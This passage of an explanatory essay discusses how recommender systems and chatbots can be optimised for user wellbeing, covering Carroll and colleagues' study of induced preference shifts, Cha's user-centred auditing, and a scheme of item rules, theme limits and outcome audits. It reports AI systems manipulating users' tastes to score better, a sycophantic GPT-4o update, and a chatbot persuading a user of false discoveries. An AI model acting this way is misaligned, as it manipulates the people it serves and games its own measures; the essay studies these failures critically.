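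A system can also raise its users' average wellbeing by driving unhappy people away. If 90 users score 70 for wellbeing and 10 score 40, the average is 67, but it rises to 70 if the 10 unhappy users leave. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for an improvement by surveying everyone they assigned to the experiment, including those who stopped using the product.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examines recommenders that plan ahead. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that were easier for the feed to satisfy. The researchers judged each recommender by how much users would value its choices given their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

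| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead scored best when judged by the tastes it had helped create and worst when judged by the other two sets of tastes. An engagement measure would have ranked it first. The penalty reversed this by giving all three sets equal weight, with some loss of engagement.

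Carroll and colleagues deliberately made some tastes easier to serve, so their simulation shows that planning ahead can go wrong in this way, not that it usually does. They also point out that their penalty may block harmless changes. A person recovering from an eating disorder may lose interest in dieting videos, and a good system should allow that change. Penalising every departure from their original tastes would pull the person back towards the videos.

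### Who decides what counts as better off?

Optimising a system requires a single number to maximise, even if the outcomes conflict. If a chatbot relieves loneliness but increases dependence, someone has to decide how much dependence is worth accepting, and users, parents and doctors may disagree.

It also matters when the effect is measured. A chatbot might help someone think through leaving an unhappy marriage. Three months later she could be more distressed than if she had stayed, and two years later much less distressed. Training the chatbot to minimise distress at three months would discourage the conversation that eventually helped her.

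Some people will object to any company making these choices for them. An adult who enjoys bleak films may not want a formula to replace them with comedies, even if the comedies would improve their mood. The objection is weaker when people choose the setting themselves or when the aim is to protect children. It also does not justify leaving current systems alone, because a feed that maximises clicks also shapes what people want, and few users chose that objective.

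Protecting vulnerable people also requires knowing who they are. RankAid assumes that some other method has estimated each user's vulnerability, perhaps from their posts or searches. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are in crisis, and a detector flags 90 of them and 5% of the rest. It would flag 585 people, and the platform would hold a sensitive and mistaken record about each of the 495 who are not in crisis.

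Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that this burden falls unevenly. People whose needs match a chatbot's defaults can use it safely without revealing much. Others must keep correcting it or disclose more about themselves, and the chatbot may respond to what they disclose with a stereotype. What a person finds harmful can also change. Someone who at first enjoys food suggestions based on their culture may later find them reductive.

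Cha would let users mark harmful moments during a conversation and explain them if they wish. They could also adopt or reject other people's descriptions, so they wouldn't have to explain everything themselves. This gives people more control, but it covers only harm they notice. A user whose chatbot has persuaded him that he discovered faster-than-light travel would probably mark nothing.

### Item rules, theme limits and outcome audits

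A company could avoid several of these problems by using different measures for different tasks. It would keep rules for individual items with severe content, such as instructions for suicide, and limit how much content on certain repeated themes each person receives. It would then measure outcomes in experiments to check whether the rules and limits work, but would not use those outcomes as a reward in training.

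Item scores suit severe content because a single item can do serious damage and a classifier can act before anyone sees it. People also broadly agree on what to block. Cha, who otherwise argues that people define harm differently, leaves out slurs and overtly abusive content for this reason.

Limiting how many videos a person sees on one theme reduces repetition without requiring a diagnosis. The platform needs only each person's viewing history, which it already has. It can apply the same limit to everyone, and most people would never reach it. In the earlier example of a feed with twenty dieting videos, each pair added extra harm, bringing the total to 11.5 units. A limit of five, with the other fifteen places going to different themes, would reduce the total to 2.5, although the summed score would stay at 2.0.

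A system that is not trained on outcomes is not rewarded for changing people's answers. An audit can also report loneliness and dependence separately, so nobody has to combine them into one number before the results are in. It needs sensitive information only from people who agree to take part. If the volunteers are people known to be vulnerable, the experiment can be far smaller than one on all users.

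The arrangement has weaknesses, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Facebook's test of a theme limit reduced exposure, but Facebook did not report whether anyone felt better. If total harm is just the sum of the item scores, replacing dieting videos with others of the same score would achieve nothing. A limit could also keep useful videos from a nutrition student or someone who finds recovery stories helpful. Themes are harder to define for a chatbot, and refusing to answer a person's fortieth question about their illness could be cruel. The chatbot could instead change how it answers, a milder approach suggested by OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry signs of serious danger into later conversations.

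Audits are too slow to catch sudden problems, so companies would still need quick measures, despite their faults. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update after three days because users complained. An annual wellbeing survey would have come too late to help.

An audit can also turn into training if a company tests ten versions and releases the one with the best survey results. The company is then selecting for high answers, much as Krueger and colleagues did when they copied their most successful programs. The pressure is much weaker than in training, because a company might make this choice a few times a year but adjust a model many thousands of times during training. An outside auditor who varied the questions could weaken it further.

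A complete ban on training with outcomes would probably go too far. The shopping chatbot improved because its training used a fact that the chatbot could not change by persuasion. Persuasion also cannot change whether a student can solve a problem unaided, but it can change how satisfied she says she is with her tutor. Companies could therefore train on outcomes that persuasion cannot change and use the others only in audits. Rewarding a tutoring chatbot for exam results would still carry some risk, because it could learn to teach to the test. Athey and colleagues suggest that using several different tests would reduce that risk.
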